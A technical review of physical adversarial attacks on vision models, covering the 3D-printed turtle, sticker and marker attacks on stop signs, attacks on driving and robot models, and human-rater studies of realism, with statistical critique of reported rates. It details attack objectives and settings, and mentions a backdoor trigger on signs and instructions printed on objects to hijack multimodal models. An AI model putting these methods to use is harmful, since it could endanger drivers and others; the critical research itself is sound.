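|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 simulated | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 200 simulated objects | 100 simulated | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 100% | 10% | 59% |

Success rates for the simulated objects varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points and a long tail of textures that worked much less often. Solid objects also needed larger changes than flat images. Their mean colour distance per pixel was about a hundred times as large, which fits Athalye and colleagues' observation that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change.

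The classifier gave the printed turtle a wrong label other than "rifle" in 16% of photographs and the baseball a wrong label other than "espresso" in 31%. Many of these labels were close in meaning to the target. The turtle's most common labels after "rifle" were "revolver" and "holster", and the classifier often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". An attacker who only wants the classifier to miss the turtle would have succeeded in 98% of photographs.

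### The ranges behind the average

Athalye and colleagues drew each setting independently. They drew all except the noise itself uniformly from a fixed range. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Flat images | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or camera distance | 0.9 to 1.4 times the size | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any | Any |
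| Shift | Anywhere within the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | – | Plain colour, 0.1 to 1.0 per channel | Plain colour, 0.1 to 1.0 per channel |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Error per colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Error per colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Camera noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

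The two rows on colour channels represent printing error. The printability measures used for the glasses rely on a printer making the same mistakes every time, but the colours of the 3D prints varied from one print to the next. Athalye and colleagues therefore treated printing error as another random transformation. Under their ranges, a red value of 0.5 in the file may come out anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, before any change in lighting. A texture that works across that range does not need accurate colours. They expected that a better printer, or a more precise model of this one, would have allowed a smaller change to the texture.

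Other ranges are narrow. The greatest camera distance is only 1.2 times the smallest, while a person crossing a room towards the turtle might start ten times as far away as they finish. The simulated backgrounds are plain colours, unlike most real rooms. The rotation range, by contrast, is wide enough to include views of the turtle's underside that hardly anyone would see in practice.

The range of viewing conditions can also be too wide for any attack to succeed. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would erase any texture.

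### What 82% measures

The LAB penalty puts into a formula a rough version of the requirement that nobody notice the attack, although some of the resulting changes were still noticeable. But a second part of the threat model remains informal. Using the notation for the admissible set $S(x)$, the damage that an attacker can do with a textured object of true class $y$ is

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x')),\,y)\big]$$

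This has no value until someone specifies both $T$ and $S(x)$. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that capturing the true distribution would require a perfect model of the physics involved. They optimise over a proxy distribution instead and add that EOT offers no guarantees for views outside it.

Athalye and colleagues did not draw their photographs from the proxy distribution either. The viewpoints were "simply the result of walking around the objects" and moving them up and down, so they decline to call them random. The 83.4% for simulated objects estimates a well-defined quantity, because another laboratory could draw new poses from the same ranges and should get about the same figure. If the turtle's 100 photographs had been a random sample, the 82% would have a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, but that margin has no clear meaning without a defined population of views.

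Suppose the classifier calls the turtle a rifle in 90% of side views and 50% of front views. A photographer who takes 80 pictures from the side and 20 from the front will count 72 + 10 = 82 successes. An equal split will give 70, and a camera fixed in front of the turtle will record about 50%. All three results are correct. The published figure firmly supports the claim that one texture can fool a classifier from many real viewpoints, which nobody had shown before for a solid object, but it does not give the chance that the texture will fool a classifier using a particular camera.

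The photographs may show easier views than the simulation did. The classifier correctly labelled every test photograph of the unaltered prints but only 68.8% of the simulated views of the ten unaltered models. People who walk round an object may rarely photograph it from odd angles, or turtles and baseballs may be easier to recognise than the average model.

Odd angles cause errors even without an adversarial texture. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed only the position, orientation and size of objects, using an image generator to produce the new views. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, correctly classified 98.0% of the original pictures, 62.6% after random changes and 18.0% at the worst poses that an optimiser found. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant, on questions about pictures fell from 75.4% to 56.3% after random changes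 and to 50.3% at poses optimised on another model. Flaws in the generated pictures probably explain part of these drops. When the researchers reproduced the worst poses with 12 real objects, OpenCLIP correctly classified 51.3% of 3,807 video frames, compared with none of the generated pictures of those poses.

An experiment on textures therefore needs to test the unaltered object in the same poses as a control. These results also show that the average result over views can be far from the result at the worst view. An attacker who places the object may be able to choose that worst view. *Extended to Reality* (2026), for example, describes an attack that puts written instructions for a multimodal language model on an object, then searches for the position and orientation that make the model follow them.

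The range of viewing conditions to optimise for depends on the use. An attacker who faces a camera fixed above a conveyor belt can optimise for a narrow range of views and probably needs only a small change to the texture, while a toy that must fool any visitor's phone needs a wide range. Defenders must also choose a range, because a certificate that covers changes of pose must specify which poses it covers. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) conclude in their review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that success with one camera or at one distance cannot support strong claims about real use.

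### Textures that work on other networks

Athalye and colleagues had full knowledge of the classifier. A texture optimised pixel by pixel or point by point against one known network can depend heavily on that network. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested this on 100 objects in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*. When they optimised the colours and positions of the points on an object's surface directly against ResNet-101, the attack produced the target label in 99.90% of rendered views on that network but in less than 9% on each of ten others.

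They then changed the attack to adjust a neural radiance field instead of setting each point's colour. They built this compact model of each object from a few photographs. It stores the object's features in a 3D grid and uses a small network to turn them into colours. The attack alters both the grid and the network, and moves points on the surface slightly. Because many points share the same parameters, their colours change together, and the result looks more like a pattern than noise. Success on ResNet-101 fell to 88.98%, but on the other ten networks it rose to between 51.54% and 89.14%.

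Huang and colleagues also made their physical test easier to repeat. They printed 20 objects and circled each one with a phone for about 20 seconds, leaving out the underside and keeping ten frames per second. Across three backgrounds and two target networks, the attack's success rate ranged from 76% to 92%, with about 200 frames per object. The path still depended on the person holding the phone, but each side of the object got a similar share of the frames.

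In simulation, the same textures partly worked on models that handle language. Against a plain white background, a detector that searches for objects by name found the target in 76.94% of cases. BLIP, a captioning model, mentioned the target in 32.33% of cases.

### Vehicles and robots

When a model answers in sentences, an attacker has no single probability to raise. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore optimised a texture for a whole car to change a driving model's internal features, the numbers it computes from a picture before it writes any words. The texture was meant to disrupt the answer to any question about the scene. They tested it in the CARLA simulator, mainly against Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving.

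The attack succeeded in 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests, an average of 54%. A random texture succeeded in 0% of all three, although it changed the wording of the answers considerably. The attack's success rate fell from 78% at five metres to 56% at ten. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack still works mainly when the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

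They used three camera angles, 22.5°, 45° and 67.5°, and at first sampled them equally. The attack often failed at 22.5°, so they gave that angle three times the weight of each other angle, and average success rose from 45% to 50% before further changes to the method. The new weights reflect where the attack was weak, not how often drivers see a car from each angle. Success declined as the angle got smaller. If the angles describe how steeply the camera looks down, as seems likely, a camera in a following car would have a flatter view than any of the three.

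Robots make the viewing conditions somewhat easier to specify, since the task largely determines what the camera sees. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language-action models, which take camera pictures and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The attacker changes only the texture of an object the robot has to handle. The physics simulator provides no gradient for surface colours, so the program draws the object in a second renderer that does and pastes it into the simulator's picture. This separates object from background in the same way as $Mx + b$.

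A simple task lasts hundreds of frames, and an error matters more at some moments than at others. Chen and colleagues weight each frame by how quickly the scene is changing, which they measure with a separate image network. In one example, the moment of grasping has a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement has a weight of 0.20. With OpenVLA, an open-source model, 88.1% of simulated trials failed under the attack with these weights, and 82.1% failed with equal weights. The failure rate was 24.1% with unaltered objects and 31.1% with random noise on the surface. With the newer model π0.5, the attack raised the failure rate from 2.8% to 69.3%.

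Each trial either completes the task or fails, so these rates don't depend on how many frames are counted from each side. They still depend on where the experimenters put the camera and the objects. On a real robot arm with 3D-printed objects, about 67% of trials failed when the team varied the objects' positions. Flat adversarial patches caused failures in 41% to 51% of trials, or 50% to 57% when designed with EOT.

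The textures also affected models other than the ones they were made for, though much less when the models came from different families. Textures made for OpenVLA caused π0.5 to fail in 28% to 37% of simulated trials, depending on the type of task.

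## Stickers on traffic signs that resemble graffiti

A stop sign is a plain red shape with one word on it, so any change is easy to see. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by making the change look like vandalism. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45". They argue that defaced signs are common and that most people expect graffiti and ignore it, so stickers shaped like graffiti hide "in the human psyche".

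This is a looser standard of inconspicuousness than in the attacks on faces and 3D objects, because a driver may notice the tampering at once. The attack still counts as inconspicuous if the driver takes it for ordinary vandalism.

Eykholt and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot access the car's computers but can walk up to the sign. They also assume the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, reasoning that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of the one in the car. Their attacks are targeted.

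### The objective and its mask

The method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p \;+\; NPS \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\Big[L\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask $M$ is a grid the same size as the classifier's input, with 1 where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by $\delta$, pixel by pixel, deletes every change outside the sticker. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large changes inside the mask, and $NPS$ is the non-printability score from the eyeglasses attack. The last term is the average loss for the target label $y^*$ over many pictures $x_i$ of the sign.

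The alignment function $T_i$ keeps the sticker in the same place on the sign in every picture. Suppose a row of four pixels has the changes (0.3, −0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and the mask is (0, 1, 1, 0). Their elementwise product is (0, −0.5, 0.4, 0). If the sign appears one pixel further to the right in another photograph, $T_i$ shifts the change to (0, 0, −0.5, 0.4). If the sign is rotated, $T_i$ rotates the change by the same angle.

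The average serves the same purpose as expectation over transformation did for the turtle, but the pictures come from a different source. The collection $X^V$ contains photographs of real signs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, as well as synthetic variations with random crops, brightness changes and geometric distortions. Eykholt and colleagues argue that purely synthetic views may miss physical effects. Their photographs record real light falling on a real sign, but software adds the sticker, so they cannot show how that light falls on the printed sticker.

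### Where the stickers go

The attack worked better with the mask in some places than in others. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that the classifier was more vulnerable to changes in some regions of a sign, and they searched for those regions in two stages. They first computed a pattern with the mask covering the whole sign, measuring the size of the change by its $l_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. They then placed a sticker-shaped mask over the regions that had changed most and recomputed the pattern with the $l_2$ norm.

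Minimizing the $l_1$ norm concentrates the change on the few pixels that matter most, which makes the result useful as a map of those pixels, while minimizing the $l_2$ norm spreads the change over the area of the sticker. Suppose that raising pixel A by one unit lowers the loss by 3, raising pixel B by one unit lowers it by 1, and the attacker needs a total reduction of 3. Raising only A, by 1, gives a change of size 1 under both norms. Raising A by 0.9 and B by 0.3 achieves the same reduction, with an $l_1$ norm of 1.2 and an $l_2$ norm of $\sqrt{0.9^2+0.3^2}$, or about 0.95. Changing A alone is therefore better under $l_1$, and changing both pixels is better under $l_2$.

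The map only guides where the stickers go, and a person still has to make them look like graffiti, which can conflict with covering the sign's weak spots. One design spelled out LOVE and HATE, and Eykholt and colleagues suggest that its lower success rate may come from mismatched regions, presumably because the lettering did not cover the weak spots well. A later method, the Targeted Attention Attack, uses a soft attention map that gives crucial pixels more weight, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024).

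### Fifteen positions and a moving car

Eykholt and colleagues built two small classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one further layer. They trained it on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of American traffic signs, and it reached 91% accuracy on test images. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German collection, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to experiment on. Its accuracy was 95.7%.

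In the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. Eight of the positions were within 10 feet, and beyond 20 feet the camera always faced the sign straight on. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label to the altered sign and the correct label to a clean sign from the same position.

For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it on a straight track at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN recognised the clean stop sign in all of its frames.

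| Change to the sign | Classifier | Target | Stationary tests | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign, subtle change | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Poster of a right-turn sign, arrow altered | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | – |
| LOVE–HATE stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
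| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

All five failures of the LOVE–HATE stickers happened within 10 feet of the sign, four of them at 5 feet. The stickers worked in all seven positions from 15 feet outwards. A car 5 feet from a stop sign should already have braked, so the overall success rate of 10 out of 15 probably understates the danger. But Eykholt and colleagues report no drive-by test of these stickers, which are the ones that most resemble graffiti; the abstract-art stickers are plain rectangular blocks.

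The drive-by tests included distances beyond 40 feet, the limit of the stationary tests. A car approaching at a steady speed from 250 feet spends 84% of the time beyond that limit. Eykholt and colleagues expected a self-driving car to classify a series of frames and use the majority result. If it does, a sticker that works in 84.8% of frames would usually fool the car. It could still fail if the frames in which it doesn't work are clustered at the point where the car has to decide.

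A more serious limitation is that a person cropped every image by hand to match the framing of the clean pictures used to compute the stickers. When a program cropped the images at random, keeping most or all of the sign in view, the abstract-art stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Loose cropping therefore mainly changed which wrong label came out, and any wrong label for a stop sign is dangerous. A real car also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. These tests left out that step, though the team later extended RP2 to attack YOLO, a widely used object detector.

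The method also worked on Inception-v3, the large network that misclassified the turtle. One sticker made it classify a microwave as a "phone" from 9 of 10 positions, and another made it classify a coffee mug as a "cash machine" from 10 of 14.

Newer networks are still somewhat vulnerable. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a repeat of the attack with two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real "Speed Limit 35" sign. Four standard networks each classified the sign from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres. They misclassified it in ten of the 16 cases, even though the bars had been designed on other models.

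### A photograph in place of a test

Eykholt and colleagues print a photograph of a real stop sign with graffiti next to a picture of their altered sign to show that the stickers would not arouse suspicion. They write that most people would not find the real sign suspicious, but they report no test in which people judged either sign.

Their argument holds only if people ignore graffiti on signs and mistake these particular stickers for graffiti. The photograph shows only that vandalised signs exist. Somebody who walks past the sign every day might find neat black and white rectangles odder than a scrawled name, or might not notice them at all. Both reactions are plausible, and the 15 photographs from measured positions cannot show which is more likely, because they test the classifier rather than people's reactions.

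For a given mask, a program can easily check whether an altered sign is admissible by comparing it with the original and confirming that nothing outside the mask has changed. But the formula allows any mask, including one that covers the whole sign, as in the poster attack. Before the optimisation starts, a person decides that LOVE and HATE are acceptable shapes, or that a few rectangles count as abstract art.

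*FIGhost* (2025) offers criteria for that decision. It describes a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with a network's training so that a chosen mark on a sign later triggers an error. To choose the mark, the researchers scored examples of real graffiti on signs by how common the depicted object is, how many colours it has, how much it interferes with reading the sign, how close it is to the centre and how much area it covers. They added up the scores and chose a red heart in the upper half of the sign. These criteria are more explicit than a photograph, but they don't all serve the same purpose. The researchers preferred a single colour, for example, because it is easier to apply. None of the scores measures whether a passer-by would become suspicious.

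An attack can also learn the look of graffiti from examples, much as the 2019 eyeglasses attack learned from pictures of glasses on sale. Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!*, a laboratory notice about an October 2026 conference paper, describes such an attack by Zhuge, Tsuruoka and colleagues, which uses a generative model trained on graffiti. The attack adjusts the design inside that model, then refines its position on the sign without using the recogniser's internals. According to the notice, the attack had a success rate of up to 72.8% across digital, simulated and physical tests.

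### Lines drawn with a marker pen

Graffiti usually involves a pen or a spray can, while RP2 needs a printer and scissors. Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, restricted the attacker to a few straight black lines, as thick as a whiteboard marker would draw on an A4 sheet. The program can set only where each line begins and ends, so the limits of the tool restrict the perturbation, as the mask did for the stickers.

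Every 100 steps, the program adds ten random lines to the drawing, measures how much the loss changes when each line's ends move slightly, and keeps the most influential lines, one more than it had before. Between these rounds, it moves the ends along the gradient. On 500 ImageNet photographs, one line changed a YOLO classifier's label in 15.2% of cases, four lines in 54.8% and nine lines in 81.8%. These attacks were untargeted. Forcing a particular label proved difficult with so few lines to move.

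People do not copy lines exactly, so Khachaturov and colleagues also computed designs that tolerate drawing errors. At each step, the program makes four versions of the drawing, each with the ends of the lines shifted at random by up to 2.5% of the image size in either direction and a quarter of the drawn pixels erased, and adds up their losses. RP2 handles changes of distance and angle in the same way.

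Four participants then copied the lines by eye onto printed photographs with a black marker, and the researchers scanned the results. They counted only pictures that the classifier still recognised after printing and scanning, and for which the digital attack had worked. The label changed in 77.8% of cases with the error-tolerant designs and in 46.2% with the ordinary ones. These percentages match 21 of 27 drawings and 18 of 39, so the samples were probably small. On paper, error-tolerant designs with three to seven lines always worked, but those with eight to 12 lines worked in only 68.4% of cases, perhaps because people found longer sets of lines harder to copy.

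In another test, four participants each followed a printed picture to stick black tape around a paper cup, leaving the cup itself uncovered. The classifier had labelled the scene without tape "beer glass" with 87% confidence, and every participant's copy changed the label.

None of these tests used a traffic sign, yet the paper's main practical example is a stop sign with a few graffiti marks. Khachaturov and colleagues say a human driver would not look at it twice. They cite research on how people recognise misspelled words, object shapes and objects in unusual arrangements. That research helps to explain why a driver can still read a marked sign, but it does not address whether the driver would wonder who drew the marks and why.

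### Simulated wear and damage

A sign can also look damaged without anyone touching it. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack disguised as fading, rust, cracks and dirt. The researchers collected 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones and trained a generative network to turn a clean sign into a damaged one. A list of numbers called the damage style code determines what the damage looks like.

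The attack changes this code, and the generator turns the code into an image. The attack starts with a random code that produces ordinary-looking damage. It then tries 30 variations, changing each value in the code by no more than a fixed percentage, and keeps the variation that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. If the label has not changed, it widens the range and tries again from the best code so far. In the first round a value can change by up to 10%, so 0.8 can become anything between 0.72 and 0.88, and by the fifteenth round it can change by up to 150%. The attacker needs to see the classifier's confidence scores but not its parameters.

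The attack may change any part of the sign, but it is limited by the generator, which has learned to produce damage, and by a ceiling on the strength of the variations. Irshad and colleagues set this ceiling at the strength at which about 98% of attacks succeeded on test images. They chose not to base it on what people would accept, because they considered such a threshold subjective.

They do check realism afterwards. They define natural damage as wear from causes such as sun, rain and dust, and measure the statistical distance between their generated signs and a collection of real damaged ones. The distance was 25.5, compared with 37.0 for a method that only alters colours. This measure compares whole collections of images, so an individual sign could still look unrealistic. They also asked people to rate the signs for realism.

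In digital tests, the attack caused eight classifiers to make errors in an average of 91.4% of cases on one set of signs and 93.3% on another. The physical evidence is much more limited. Irshad and colleagues printed a clean and an altered "50" speed-limit sign and photographed them with a phone indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. They show examples of errors but give no overall success rate.

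They describe this kind of damage as emerging passively over time. Weather wears signs down, but it will not produce the specific pattern computed for the attack. Someone would have to print or paint that pattern on, and a sign that rusted overnight might look strange to the people who maintain it. Ordinary damage causes some errors without any attacker. A classifier trained in the usual way recognised 90.1% of real damaged signs, and adding the simulated damage to its training raised this to 95.4%.

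### Posters that a detector reads as signs

An attacker can also alter something other than a sign so that the car recognizes it as one. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes an early version of this attack that used adverts and logos. Sign-recognition systems of the time searched for circular shapes and sometimes detected round logos by mistake. These mistakes did little harm because the classifier's confidence was low and its label kept changing. The attack altered the logo until the classifier consistently gave it a chosen sign label with high confidence.

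Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, create such images with a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description. The attacker describes a stop sign but replaces the word on it with, for example, a painted ghost. The program then adjusts the model's inputs, including the random noise from which it generates the picture, to reduce

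$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d$$

The detection loss $L_d$ is the squared gap between the detector's score for "stop sign" and its threshold for reporting one, averaged over the candidate boxes that best fit the object. If the threshold is 0.6 and a box's score is 0.4, the box adds 0.2² = 0.04, and once the score reaches 0.6, the box adds nothing. The similarity loss $L_s$ uses CLIP, a picture-and-text model, to measure how far the picture is from a shortened description that keeps the ghost and leaves out the stop sign.

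The written description and the similarity loss replace the mask, but neither sets a strict limit. There is no original sign to compare the poster with. In simulated tests, the attack on stop signs succeeded 82.2% of the time with the similarity loss and 88.6% without it. But without it, the pictures often contained the word STOP, and people could read the poster as a real stop sign.

Ma and colleagues printed the designs as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. Overall, the detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. The fake 5 km/h speed limit worked in at least 96.6% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. In sunny tests from straight ahead, the stop-sign poster also worked on six detectors it had not been designed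 for, at average rates of 64% to 100%. The fake signs worked on two production cars as well.

A poster of this kind must not look like a traffic sign to people, and it must look like something that belongs at the roadside. Ma and colleagues asked human participants about both.

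## Human raters as judges of realism

The claim that nobody would notice an attack is a claim about people, so several research groups have shown altered pictures to volunteers and asked what they thought. The answers are hard to compare because papers use "natural", "realistic" and "stealthy" for at least four different properties.

Suppose an attacker has put stickers on a stop sign. The change is *undetectable* if people cannot tell the altered sign from the clean one. The sign is *natural-looking* if people take it, stickers included, for a real sign in ordinary condition. It is *unsuspicious on the spot* if passing drivers and pedestrians do not suspect an attack. It *keeps its class* if people still call it a stop sign.

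These properties often come apart. Anyone can see stickers that spell LOVE and HATE, and anyone can still read the sign underneath. A camouflage suit looks natural on a clothes rack and odd in a bank. Physical attacks depend mostly on being unsuspicious on the spot, but researchers usually ask about something else:

| Question to the rater | Property it tests | Needed for comparison |
|---|---|---|
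| Which of these two pictures is more realistic? | Undetectable | 50%, the result of guessing |
| Is this picture natural, yes or no? | Natural-looking | Share of "yes" answers for unaltered pictures |
| How natural is this, on a scale? | Natural-looking, by degree | Ratings of ordinary objects by the same people |
| What is this object? | Keeps its class | Share of people who name the unaltered object correctly |
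| Is this unambiguously a bird? | Keeps its class | A rule for when judges disagree |

### The original beside the altered picture

The most direct way to test whether people can detect a change is to show them the altered picture next to the original. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) did this for an attack that moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The program calculates a small shift for every pixel and penalises neighbours that move differently, so outlines bend slightly and the picture shows little of the speckle other attacks leave.

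Xiao and colleagues altered 600 photographs. In each trial, a participant saw the altered and original versions side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. About five people judged each pair. The 93 participants gave 2,740 answers and chose the altered picture in 47.01% ± 1.96 of trials. The researchers conclude that the altered pictures are almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

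A calculation that is not in their paper suggests that people could tell the difference slightly. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, for a share $p$ of $n$ independent answers is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4701 \times 0.5299}{2740}} \approx 0.0095$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which here is about 1.9 percentage points, close to the published ±1.96. If the published figure is such an interval, the true share probably lies between 45.05% and 48.97%, below the 50% that guessing would give. The calculation treats all answers as independent, but one person could judge up to 50 pairs, so the real interval is wider if some participants were much better than others.

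The effect is small. If people either spot the altered picture or guess, they spotted it in about 6% of trials and guessed in the other 94%. Half of those guesses would be right, which gives the 53% of trials in which they chose the original. But an average can hide large differences between pictures. The same 53% would result if everyone spotted the change in 36 of the 600 pairs and nobody could see it in the rest. In that case, an attacker who knew which 36 to avoid could use only changes that people can't see.

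This design is stricter than most real situations, where a passer-by has no clean copy of the sign for comparison. It is also irrelevant to attacks that change an object openly, such as putting stickers on a stop sign, because people can see the difference in under two seconds.

### Real or not real

For visible changes, researchers more often show one picture at a time and ask whether it looks real. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage: Hiding Physical-World Attacks with Natural Styles*, did so for an attack that gives the altered region the texture of a reference photograph, such as stains or tree bark. (Borsukiewicz's face-paint study shares only the first half of the title.)

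One study attacked 150 ImageNet photographs in three ways and kept only the successful results: 122 pictures with its own natural-texture method, 132 with PGD at up to 16/255 per pixel, and 101 with a round adversarial patch. On a crowdsourcing site, 130 people gave 1,953 answers on whether individual pictures were "natural and realistic". They accepted 80.7% ± 1.53 of the natural-texture pictures, 77.3% ± 1.53 of the PGD pictures and 19.0% ± 1.68 of the patch pictures.

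The patch clearly looked less natural than the other two. Whether the 80.7% and 77.3% differ depends on what the ± figures represent, and another calculation of the writer's own helps here. If the answers were split evenly, each method received about 650, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.5 points at these percentages. The published figures therefore look like single standard errors. The gap between the two methods is 3.4 points, and its own standard error is

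$$\sqrt{1.53^2 + 1.53^2} \approx 2.2$$

A gap this large, about 1.6 standard errors, would arise by chance roughly one time in nine even if the two methods were equally convincing, so it is weak evidence that either is more convincing. Duan and colleagues claim only that their pictures are as stealthy as those with the small pixel change. This result is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish it.

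Duan and colleagues give no score for unaltered photographs, which makes the 80.7% for their altered pictures hard to interpret. If people accept 82% of ordinary ImageNet pictures as natural, the altered ones did almost as well, but if people accept 98%, they saw something wrong in many of them. The raters also judged image files, not printed objects. When Duan and colleagues printed wood textures meant to make the classifier see a street sign, PGD needed changes of up to 128/255 to work, eight times the limit in the pictures that had scored 77.3%. That score therefore applies to a version of PGD that was too weak for the printed test.

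Sharif and colleagues included the missing comparison with real designs when they tested their eyeglasses in 2019. They recruited 301 people in the United States, aged 18 to 73, and told them the team was developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns. Each person saw 15 designs copied from real glasses and 15 attack designs, in random order and on the same frame shape, and marked each as real or algorithmically generated.

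| Designs | Marked as real |
|---|---|
| Copied from real glasses | 61% |
| 2019 attack, all designs | 47% |
| 2019 attack, for image files | 49% |
| 2016 attack, for image files | 31% |
| 2016 attack, for image files, with a limit on each pixel's change | 30% |
| 2019 attack, for wearing | 45% |
| 2016 attack, for wearing | 34% |

People marked real designs as real in 61% of cases, as the first row shows. Without that baseline, 47% might suggest that people couldn't tell real designs from fake ones. Even 61% is low, probably because the pictures were flat and not photorealistic. Sharif and colleagues therefore define inconspicuous glasses as those that people mark as real about as often as they mark the real designs. By this standard, the attack designs as a group failed. The odds of a "real" answer (the number of "real" answers for each "generated" one) were 1.71 times as high for the real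 designs, a difference too large to put down to chance.

The study supports the claim that the 2019 glasses looked better than the 2016 ones. It also found that people judged the designs for more ambitious attacks less realistic. They marked 52% of designs as real when each had to hide only one person's identity from the recogniser, but 38% when each had to work for many people. They marked 43% as real when the designs also had to fool a detector of adversarial images, compared with 49% when they did not. Even a defence that attackers can beat may therefore force them to use odder-looking glasses.

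Raters were asked who had designed the glasses, but a guard wants to know whether the person wearing them looks suspicious. Someone may think a computer designed a pair of glasses and still see nothing suspicious in the wearer.

### Ratings on a scale

A numerical scale records more than a yes or no, but the scores mean little on their own because people partly judge each item against the others they see. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) tested clothes that hide the wearer from person-detection software. They chose patterns that imitate digital camouflage, which is made of small rectangles, because it is already common on ordinary clothes.

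In one study, 93 raters aged 18 to 57 scored eight T-shirt patterns from 1 ("not natural at all") to 7 ("very natural"). The patterns were drawn on the same computer model of a shirt and shown in random order on one page. The adversarial camouflage averaged 4.89. Two shirts with common textures averaged 6.08 and 5.05, and the five other adversarial patterns all scored significantly lower than the camouflage.

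Hu and colleagues call the camouflage's score of 4.89 close to those of the ordinary shirts. It is 0.16 points from one of them but 1.19 points below the other, a fifth of the scale's range. The five rival patterns may also have raised its score, since camouflage could look more ordinary next to several garish shirts than next to seven plain ones. Measuring that effect would require a second group of raters who saw a different page.

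One setting controls how far the program may rearrange the camouflage blocks to fool the detector. Here too, as Hu and colleagues raised it, the attack worked more often but the pattern looked less like camouflage. They also made real T-shirts and trousers, and the best of these fooled the detector in 85.94% of cases. The raters saw only pictures of shirts, so their ratings don't cover how realistic a person would look walking through an office in a matching camouflage top and trousers.

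Irshad and colleagues asked a smaller group to judge simulated rust and fading on traffic signs. The 32 raters were aged 23 to 35, and 17 had a background in computer vision. They rated ten sets of pictures from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Each set contained a real sign and three attacks, unlabelled and in random order, and the raters had no time limit.

| Picture | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
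|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 | 1.13 |
| Simulated wear | 3.66 | 1.26 |
| Laser beam on the sign | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| Shadow on the sign | 1.66 | 1.03 |

Irshad and colleagues say that the simulated wear closely matches real signs, but their statistical test does not compare the two. It checks only whether any of the four kinds of picture differ, and the low scores for lasers and shadows are enough to produce the statistically significant result they found.

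The paper does not make this comparison either, but its published averages allow a rough one. With 32 raters and these standard deviations, the gap of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.3, so chance could plausibly explain it. The same people rated both kinds of picture, so their individual answers would allow a more precise comparison and might show a clear difference. If the real signs in the test were in good condition, part of the gap may also come from a general tendency to rate damaged things lower.

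The raters were young, and about half had professional reasons to know what generated images look like. That could make them stricter than the public. But they saw the pictures at only 256 by 256 pixels, which hides flaws that a road worker would see up close.

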